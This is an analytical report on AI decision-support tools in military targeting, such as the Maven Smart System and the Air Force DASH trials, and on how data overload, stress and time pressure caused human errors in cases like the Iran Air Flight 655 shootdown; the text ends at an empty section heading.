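# Fast Machine Decision-Making Under Data Overload: Benefits and Risks in Military and Security Decisions

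## What is data overload in war, and what do AI tools do about it?

Data overload occurs when decision-makers receive more relevant information than they can process in the time they have. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted communications produce far more material than intelligence staffs can examine, so commanders have to decide on strikes, defences and movements while much of it remains unexamined. Over the past decade, armed forces have turned to artificial intelligence (AI) to sort this material, identify possible targets and propose what to do about them. The main US example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes an official who said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. A month later, the Marine Corps opened it to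 all its commands, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

### Too much data, in too many places

The shortage of analysts became obvious in Iraq and Afghanistan. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US drones there consistently carried more cameras than there were trained people to watch the video, and that some drones filmed around the clock with no one watching. CSIS found no precise public figures for how much the military collected, so it uses one from the satellite company Maxar (now called Vantor), whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Keeping up with Maxar's imagery alone would therefore take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365), and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar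 does.

There is some reason to doubt the number, because it comes from an executive, with no method given, and the company sells a remedy. Its chief executive told the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that Maxar uses an algorithm to tell customers what has changed in a scene. The number also counts all imagery, presumably including a lot of empty sea and farmland of no use to commanders. But nobody knows which images matter until a person or a machine has gone through them, so an automatic first pass is attractive even if most of the data turn out to be worthless.

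Scattered data adds to the problem of volume. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first chief of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply AI to drone video and which later produced the Maven Smart System. He said in March 2026 that in the years before such tools "97 percent of the time was just to get the damn data together", which left 3 percent for analysis. His figure is a recollection by someone with a stake in the story, not a measurement. He describes a different problem from Maxar's, because somebody already had the information, but it sat in another system, in a custom format or, as CSIS mentions, on a printout from a terminal somewhere else.

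Lawfare reports that Cukor helped US forces in Afghanistan adopt a Palantir data platform in 2011, several years before he began working with AI. By combining records from different sources, the platform's users discovered that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. So some of what people now credit to military AI is data integration, which means common formats, one screen, and permission to open another unit's files. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Targeting*, which studied the use of such software to resupply artillery and plan air sorties. In both cases, the main obstacle was getting the data rather than writing the software, because individual units keep much of their data in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets of their own design.

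Multi-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, make both problems worse because one staff must follow all of them. Each service brings its own sensors, networks and older equipment, and the choices multiply along with the data. A staff with 50 targets and 5 artillery batteries has 250 pairings to consider. If aircraft and ships bring the number of possible firing units to 40, it has 2,000. A staff that uses both aircraft and artillery must also coordinate their schedules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 72 hours as the lead time for planning and coordinating aircraft and crews, while Army artillery has its own, simpler cycle. The Pentagon has been trying since 2019 to connect all these sensors and weapons, and now treats Maven as a core part of the effort. CSIS notes that government auditors found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide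 the work.

### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

Much of the case for speed rests on the work of US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who described fighting as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Each side takes in information, works out what it means, picks a response and carries it out, then starts again because the situation has changed. Many officers conclude from this that the faster side wins. If one army finishes its loop while the enemy is still orienting, the enemy's decision responds to a situation that no longer exists, and the enemy falls further behind with every round. *Maven*, an article in the Marine newsletter Compass Points, calls the Maven system "an OODA Loop technology" (after the four initials) that gives Marines the edge in any conflict. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026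 book on Project Maven, says Pentagon officials expected a future war to be fought faster than humans can think.

Software speeds up some of the four steps more than others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that it helps most with observing and orienting, where it parses raw intelligence and combines scattered pieces into one picture. It can then help with deciding by generating and ranking courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a military task.

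Speed helps only if the orienting is roughly right, a condition that enthusiasts tend to skip. A staff that misreads the situation and acts at once makes its mistake sooner. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) adds a separate objection from Shashank Joshi of The Economist, that hitting targets quickly is an operational achievement but provides no mechanism for connecting those targets to the aims of the war. Attempts to generate targets faster than an enemy can respond date back to Vietnam and Cold War nuclear planning, according to Defense One.

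For strikes, the loop is a targeting cycle of finding a possible target, checking it, choosing a weapon, striking and assessing the result. In the US version, as Joshi describes it, a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the units that will fly.

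### One target's route through the Maven Smart System

A targeting officer in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps gave an unusually concrete public account of his unit's use of this process in 2023, in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Details will have changed since, but the sequence matches the one CSIS describes from more recent Pentagon demonstrations. Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher parked in a field.

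US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected to Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The sources include satellite images, drone video, ground radar, signals intelligence and documents, and Maven puts them together on a single map.

Computer-vision models, programs trained on example pictures to recognise kinds of objects, then process the image. The corps tests them on classes of equipment such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. Where a model finds a match, the software marks the spot (in video, with a yellow box) and, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, attaches a confidence score. The detection goes straight onto a live map layer, where the artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts see it at the same time.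 At this point the staff know only that an object of a certain class is probably there. Finding out whether it is a decoy and who is standing next to it takes other sensors and human judgement.

The next step is human review, in which a person checks the machine's output before anyone acts on it. Analysts accept or reject the detection, and developers use their decisions to improve the model. The staff then check the launcher against documents the commander approved in advance: a list of the targets most worth hitting, standards a sighting must meet to count as a target, and a table of how to attack each kind of target.

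The value of this review depends heavily on how long people have for it. The corps holds an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour", in which organisers inject thousands of detections to stress the analysts. Probasco (2024) explains in *Building the Tech Coalition* that Army leaders hope to reach that rate in battle, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike. She reports that the targeting cell has about 20 people. If they split 1,000 decisions an hour evenly, each person has about 72 seconds per decision, or less if more than one person must review it.

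Once the launcher passes, it goes into a part of Maven called Target Workbench, where staff rank it against other targets. An algorithm proposes units that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one and gives the order, which goes electronically to the artillery's fire-control system or to an air operations centre. Afterwards the same sensor feeds show the damage, and Maven can store the assessment. In January 2023 the corps ran this chain with live ammunition. Its cell sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired. The cell also passed a track through an air operations centre to a B-52, which dropped bombs at a base in North Carolina. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the same work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

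According to Defense One, Maven also draws on standing military databases to identify potential targets, so some targets do not start as detections. A building's entry can stay in such a database for years, and the software uses it even if it is no longer accurate.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, arrived later. In November 2024, Palantir and the AI company Anthropic announced that Anthropic's model Claude would run on classified networks through Palantir's software. An officer can ask such a model questions in ordinary English and use it to query uploaded documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US mapping-intelligence agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. GZERO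 Media (2026), drawing on Manson, reports that language models raised the number of targets processed a day from about 1,000 to 5,000.

Accounts differ on how large a part the language model plays in the decision. Defense One, following Joshi, describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps synchronise Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Batir describes a larger role, in which the model drafts courses of action and so shapes the commander's options. His account seems safer to plan around, and it would apply to any model used this way. During 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to drop Claude in a dispute over contract terms, which Anthropic took to court, and other companies have since agreed to provide models for classified networks.

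### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts data and recommends or ranks actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Wood and colleagues complain that debates about "military AI" conflate the two, so people raise objections to one kind of system that only apply to the other. Automatic engagement is older than the current debate suggests. The US air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which date from the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch that mode on.

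A weapon with some automation may need a person to approve each action (a human "in the loop"), or it may act unless a person interrupts it (a human "on the loop"). If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or confused, the first kind of weapon won't fire, but the second will.

Real systems blur these categories somewhat. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026 that their software can connect everything from sensor to weapon once a human operator approves a target. In an example Rozouvan gives in *Special Report*, the target data go directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. People approve twice in that arrangement, so it still counts as decision support. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction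 is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. That seems right, but even with an approval button, the machine is in control if the operator approves everything on the screen.

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, including following it when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right or known to be more reliable.

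In practice, it can be hard to tell aversion from good sense. Maven's first models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, and operators, with good reason, stopped using them, as Manson recalled in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). But she also describes a case where US forces were about to strike and an algorithm very quickly detected a farmer walking across the field. The humans took about 40 seconds to notice him, though they still called off the strike in time.

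### The two claims

Supporters claim that AI relieves overloaded people and avoids the errors that fear, fatigue and stress cause. According to the same broadcast's summary, Cukor thinks people get tired and do better when machines help them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly describe the promise that AI can process more information more quickly than a human commander, without needing sleep or succumbing to stress. They rightly call it a presumption that this will improve decisions as well as speed them up. CSIS makes a stronger claim, that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed, output and staff numbers and includes no error rates.

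Critics claim that AI produces new errors faster and in greater numbers than people can check. This can be true even if the average decision improves. A staff that halves its error rate while making ten times as many decisions makes five times as many errors and has less time to catch each one. Defense One argues that in the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Maven let targeting move faster than humans could validate the steps.

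## How do overload, time pressure and fear distort human decisions?

The case for relieving people with machines depends on how badly people decide without them. Too much information, too little time, acute stress and fatigue commonly impair decisions in a command post. These conditions tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate, but each impairs decisions in a different way, and software would help with some more than others.

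### Four causes of error

Too much information mainly overloads working memory, the limited store in which people hold facts while they use them. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) estimates that a naval officer with full data would use about twelve variables, such as speed, altitude and radar emissions, to identify an approaching aircraft and judge whether it is hostile. For six aircraft, that is about 72 values, many of which change by the minute. Officers forget some values, attach others to the wrong aircraft, or focus on one aircraft and neglect the rest.

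Hutchins and her co-authors worked on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a US Navy research programme. In its baseline experiment, six teams went through four simulated air defence scenarios that were deliberately crowded and ambiguous. The researchers counted only errors that could cost lives or seriously embarrass the country. They found an average of 14, ranging from 9 to 22, and the teams took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as doing nothing about an aircraft that had come close enough to fire. Shooting wrongly was rare, making up 3% of the errors that the researchers attributed to a team losing track of the situation, compared with 29% for wrongly issued warnings. The researchers blamed limits of attention and memory for many of the failures. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it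 from the errors and did not measure it directly.

People with only a minute to decide can't use the textbook method, which is to list the options, rate each one on several weighted criteria and add up the scores. Instead, they consider one or two options and fall back on habit. Time pressure also affects how people use a machine's advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of US ambulance crews, cites experiments in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion if they had little time to look at the problem beforehand. People who had enough time after receiving the suggestion were less likely to follow it blindly.

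Sometimes decision-makers have no good moment to act. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith describe rules that require a ship's crew to verify that an aircraft has left its own country's airspace before warning it. Near a coast, a hostile aircraft can often fire on the ship before leaving that airspace.

Acute stress narrows attention and makes thinking less flexible. Fear can make people hold back from violence, but it can also harm performance. Hou and colleagues summarise a simulation in which LeBlanc and colleagues had paramedics treat a cardiac patient. Under high stress, the paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. Stress seems to spare drilled routines but impair the ability to put information together, which paramedics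 need in unusual cases.

Fatigue builds up over hours of work or lost sleep, and a tired person's attention lapses even when nothing frightening is happening. In real incidents, its effects can rarely be separated from those of other pressures. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who tried to explain one sailor's behaviour in the disaster described next listed fatigue together with combat, stress and tension, and no one can now tell how much each contributed. A machine's most obvious advantage is probably that it does not tire, although the people who check it still do.

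### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles.

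The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The crew also knew that an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark the year before, after the Stark's captain judged the aircraft harmless. As the Airbus approached, one of the Vincennes's guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

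| Minutes after detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | New track at 47 nautical miles, transponder code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 6,160 feet and climbing, at 34 miles, still only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 4 | 7,000 feet and climbing, at 29 miles | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft |
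| 5 | About 10,000 feet and climbing, at 20 miles | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 6 | 11,230 feet and climbing, at 16 miles | Shortly afterwards, the tactical information coordinator starts reporting a descent |
| 7 | 12,950 feet and climbing, at 10 miles | The ship launches two missiles |

The F-14 report came from the way the identification equipment worked. An aircraft's transponder answers a ship's electronic query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft can both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the area his device was querying did not move with it. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered instead, with weather conditions carrying its signal unusually far. The reply appeared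 once. The supervisor announced it over the internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain.

From then on, the evidence was consistent with either an airliner or an attack. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, but its pilots were busy with the climb and with air traffic control and were probably not listening to the distress frequency. The ship detected no radar signal from it, which would also be true of an F-14 with its radar switched off. It was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, which Rogers thought unusual for an airliner, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. The supervisor had checked the commercial schedule for the flight, but it had left 27 minutes late.

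The crews' recent experience supported the same conclusion. In the month before the incident, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial ones. Crews had rarely had to deal with an airliner as a possible threat, even though at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July.

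The false descent is harder to explain, because the coordinator's own console showed the aircraft climbing. He may have misread it, or read out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. The Navy's medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the descent on as fact without looking at the readout on his console. Rogers could not easily catch the mistake because the large screens did not show live altitudes and he was watching the gunboats.

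It isn't clear how much the false reports of a descent influenced Rogers's decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they were unlikely to have been decisive, given how little time Rogers had. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought they may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computers. The timeline gives Crist's view some support. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers already believed it was an F-14 but held his fire. By the time he decided to fire, it was closer and people were shouting that it was diving.

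Several sailors later misremembered the aircraft's altitude as about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced the figure recalled by the air controllers' supervisor to a reading 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling. The errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first account, of a fast, diving aircraft outside its corridor, with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted it on all three points.

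The US military was investigating itself, so its conclusions that nobody was negligent and that Iran shared the blame deserve some suspicion. Its account of the crew's errors is more credible because it rests on the ship's recordings and embarrassed the Navy. The explanation of those errors as "scenario fulfillment" is less certain than the recordings, since the doctors arrived after the hearings had closed and already knew the outcome they were explaining.

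### Did Aegis identify the aircraft as civilian?

People often tell this story as one in which the crew overruled a correct machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), for example, write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to illustrate the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation does not support this version. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis had recorded a steady climb and a Mode III code, both consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed commercial routes. The only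 identifications in the system were entered by people, first as "assumed enemy" and later as "F-14".

The crew failed to read correct data on their own consoles. They did not reject a machine's advice, because the machine gave none. If Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew had ignored it, the lesson for AI would be that people should trust machines more. The actual failure suggests a need for better displays and a habit of checking spoken reports against the recorded data.

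### What the Navy learned

The Navy disciplined no one. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also started TADMUS to study how stress affects such decisions and how to reduce the harm.

In early simulator tests, experienced crews repeated some of the Vincennes's mistakes. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers remembered climbing aircraft as descending, confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and kept their first assessment of an aircraft regardless of later information. These crews were not under fire, which suggests that a busy room and an overloaded memory can be enough to make officers mistake a climb for a descent, even without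 fear of death.

The researchers then built a new display that drew each aircraft's past path, so officers no longer had to remember it, and put an arrow beside the altitude to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One panel showed which defensive actions were due, the earliest and latest times for each, and which ones the crew had already taken. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe it. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, a companion paper by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, explains that this panel was meant to counter the tendency to form one or two early hypotheses and then defend them. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before they fired, so the designers did not filter it.

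Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype display and two without, in a varied order so that practice would not favour either condition. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. They also spent less time asking each other what was going on. Morrison and colleagues could not tell which panels produced the gains, and they tested their own design in a simulator with only a few teams. Still, comparing each team with itself is a sensible method, and the teams improved at tasks that crews had failed at before.

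This trial also bears on the popular claim that decisions improve as information increases, then get worse past some point. More information surely helps at first, because two or three facts about an aircraft rarely settle what it is. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 as suspect, but between those heights they need other clues. Flight 655 spent its last two minutes in that middle band, where more information should have helped. The difficulty comes when an officer has to keep in mind a dozen facts about each of several aircraft.

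But the turning point seems to depend on more than the amount of data. The TADMUS display gave officers an extra screen and hid nothing from them, yet they did better, when they should have done worse if volume alone were the problem. The trial did not increase the amount of information step by step, so it doesn't establish where performance peaks or whether it follows a smooth curve. The evidence better fits a more cautious claim that people do worse once they have to remember and combine more than they can manage, and that good presentation raises that limit.

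### The Uruzgan strike

A strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 has become a standard example of a drone crew overloaded with video and messages. US special forces were hunting insurgents with Afghan troops when a Predator drone flown from Nevada spotted three vehicles about seven miles away, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The troops mistook the convoy for a Taliban force trying to outflank them. Helicopters fired on it and killed up to 23 civilians, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

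The crew had the crucial information. Investigators found that two children had been seen among the vehicles before the strike, and that the drone operators "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was civilian, according to the Stars and Stripes article *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The military's summary blamed training, communication and decision-making.

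Overload may well have contributed, since a crew that has to watch video while answering messages has less attention for a small figure beside a truck. But expectation explains the published findings at least as well, because the crew saw evidence against the attack story and discounted it, much as the Vincennes's coordinator did with his altitude readout. Software that finds children in video would help a crew that missed them much more than a crew that saw them and explained them away.

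Time pressure played some part too. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the site Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs a moment at 5:31 a.m. when the commander of an AC-130 gunship overhead warned that he could stay only about five more minutes without a fire mission. A limit like that turns an open question into a choice between striking now and losing the chance. It cannot be the whole explanation, because helicopters, not the gunship, eventually attacked.

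### Experts who decide well under pressure

Experienced people can still decide well under pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein argued that experienced people in fields such as firefighting and military command rarely compare options. They recognise a familiar kind of situation, recall what usually works, and briefly check whether it would work this time. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It is fast and takes little working memory, so a lack of time hurts an expert much less than it hurts a novice who has to reason from scratch.

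Naval officers seem to rely mostly on recognising familiar situations. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of Aegis command teams in which 87% of the exchanges about what was happening involved matching events to earlier experience, and 12% involved building a new explanation. When the officers chose what to do, they recognised a suitable tactic from their rules 94% of the time.

This is good evidence about how experts decide, but much weaker evidence that they decide correctly. The Vincennes's coordinator also recognised a pattern, but he wrongly saw an F-14 on an attack run. His ship had top ratings for training and readiness but had never been in combat before that morning. Recognition works when a person has seen many similar cases and learned how they turned out. Firefighters often get this feedback. A crew that may meet one real attack in a career has to learn from exercises, and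 if every suspicious aircraft in them turns out to be hostile, the crew will learn to assume that suspicious aircraft are hostile. Fogarty recommended that some practice targets fly like airliners.

Stress can also help. Hou and colleagues summarise research in which its effect depends on whether people feel able to meet the demands on them. Those who do treat the situation as a challenge, and stress can then sharpen their attention and movements. When people feel that the demands exceed their resources, they treat the situation as a threat, and their working memory and organisation tend to suffer. Training, or a tool that takes on some of the load, can plausibly move a person from threat to challenge. Removing stress altogether might make people less alert.

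### Errors a machine could remove

Hutchins and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between two limits on performance. A decision is resource-limited when people have the information but lack the attention or memory to use it, and data-limited when the sensors do not provide enough information to settle the question, however hard people think.

Machines are well suited to preventing the resource-limited errors. A computer does not mix up two track numbers or lose the record of a warning it has sent. On the Vincennes, software could have compared each spoken altitude with the radar record and raised an alarm when they differed. Live departure data would have shown that the scheduled flight was late. Some of the remedies hardly need AI. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screen and to look for a way to make the transponder query follow the selected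 aircraft. The TADMUS display also improved performance without machine learning, which sets a fairly high standard for newer tools in trials such as the US Air Force's with overloaded officers.

Data-limited errors are much harder to remove. When an aircraft flies towards a ship and does not answer, faster processing does not reveal whether it is attacking the ship, harassing it, or has no working radio for that frequency. Software needs a starting assumption about such an aircraft, and people supply it. If the designers had given the software the same intelligence warnings as the crew and programmed it to treat unknown aircraft from Bandar Abbas as enemies, it could have reached the crew's conclusion sooner. It might still have judged the altitude more accurately than the crew did.

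## Do AI tools help overloaded staffs decide faster and better?

AI tools help staffs do some tasks much faster, in several trials at least five times as fast. There is less evidence that they improve decisions, and most of it comes from armed forces testing tools they already wanted to adopt.

### The 20-person targeting cell

The best-known result comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the US cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history.

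The claim that far fewer people did equally good work is more about manpower than the quality of decisions. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. She left out details of the system because the military was using it in operations, and she gives no count of targets or errors for either cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked on the analysis with their research centre at Georgetown University. They date the corps's achievement to 2022, two years after a first test that did not go especially well.

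The ratio of 100 to 1 probably overstates how much the software helped. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The count of 20 people in the cell doesn't seem to include those engineers. The older cell was also fighting a real war, with the sensors and networks of 2003.

Some of the gain came from data integration rather than AI, because Maven gave artillery staffs easy access to satellite images that they had lacked before. Soldiers switched off detection algorithms when they noticed them becoming less accurate, so they evidently found the rest of the system useful without them. Still, even a true ratio of 10 to 1 would be a very large saving.

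### DASH-1 and DASH-2

The US Air Force has published more numbers, from a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Its planners have mapped more than 50 command-and-control decisions, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, and each of the 2025 trials covered one kind of decision. Companies watch military crews work without AI, then have about two weeks to write software to help them. The Air Force holds the trials in an unclassified office in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts them, told DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that the organisers deliberately put the crews under pressure to make decisions.

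In the first trial, in April 2025, US and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. According to the initial analysis in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, they decided seven times as fast with AI, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The officer in charge said the machines' errors were on par with human error. Everyone used the AI second, so practice may explain part of the improvement, though it is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain. The Navy's TADMUS trial avoided this problem by varying the order.

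DASH-2, held that summer, tested software for choosing the best available weapon against an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Officials described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and said that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70% to more than 90%.

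Major General Robert Claude was more cautious when he spoke to reporters that September. He said people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference in speed at 400-fold. But the general said the AI tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Their errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, and reviewers need more expertise to spot subtle errors than absurd ones.

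The two statements can both be true, because people also propose plans that would fail, but the software generates far more plans. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, of which 90 would be invalid at 70% validity and 30 at 90%. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem.

In practice, the software would rank the options and the officer would look at the first few. The quality of those few therefore matters much more than the total number of options, but the published results give only the total and an overall validity rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, argues that a large set is useful in itself because commanders can pursue several attacks at once and keep alternatives open as the situation changes. This is plausible for perhaps ten different plans, but less so for 300, many of which presumably differ only in small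 details.

Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives a historical reason to distrust such counts. The Pentagon measured progress in Vietnam by the number of enemy dead, so units exaggerated the number. He cites a later study in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Options per hour are also easy to count, and a company can raise the figure without helping anyone decide.

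### DASH-3

The strongest claim for better decisions comes from DASH-3, in September 2025. Six company teams and one military team built tools to generate complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant output that a language model presents as fact.

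Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and set them multi-domain problems with a one-hour limit, outside what they normally trained for. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and data. Ohlund said the computer does not forget, but people under pressure often forgot or misremembered the roughly 20 pages of documents that everyone, including the software teams, had received beforehand.

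These conditions make 48% a poor estimate of how well experienced planners do their normal jobs. But they resemble the situation the tools are meant for, in which a staff has too much unfamiliar material and too little time. The trial is therefore decent evidence that software can remove the memory errors that caused trouble in the Navy's simulators.

Data preparation is a more serious problem. The company behind the 97% tool had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Staffs in a real operation often can't get the data at all, let alone in a tidy format. The organisers included weather only by announcing effects such as a closed airfield, so DASH-3 may not have tested the kind of mistake that Claude described in DASH-2.

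The comparison also compares the best tool with the people as a group. Neither Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, nor Breaking Defense gives scores for the other tools, the number of participants or the method of judging validity. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

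### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three of these functions in a trial called MASH. One tool identified possible actions against a target, a second matched weapons to the target, and a third built the course of action. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says his team used the software to finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier.

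That works out at 8 to 12 minutes per task. One officer's recollection in a press release is weak evidence, and his team had also practiced for a week. But Sochia's five- or six-fold gain was for people using a tool, unlike the 400-fold figure from DASH-2, which was for the tool alone. His figure is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH-1, where people also used the tools. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the machine's speed advantage disappears once people have to read the output, check it and choose.

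Firmer results were not yet available when Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that analysis was continuing and "initial trends" matched the earlier successes. After the next DASH trial that summer, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quoted the lead researcher as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources, but it gave no accuracy or workload figures to support this.

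### Planning in Army and Marine staffs

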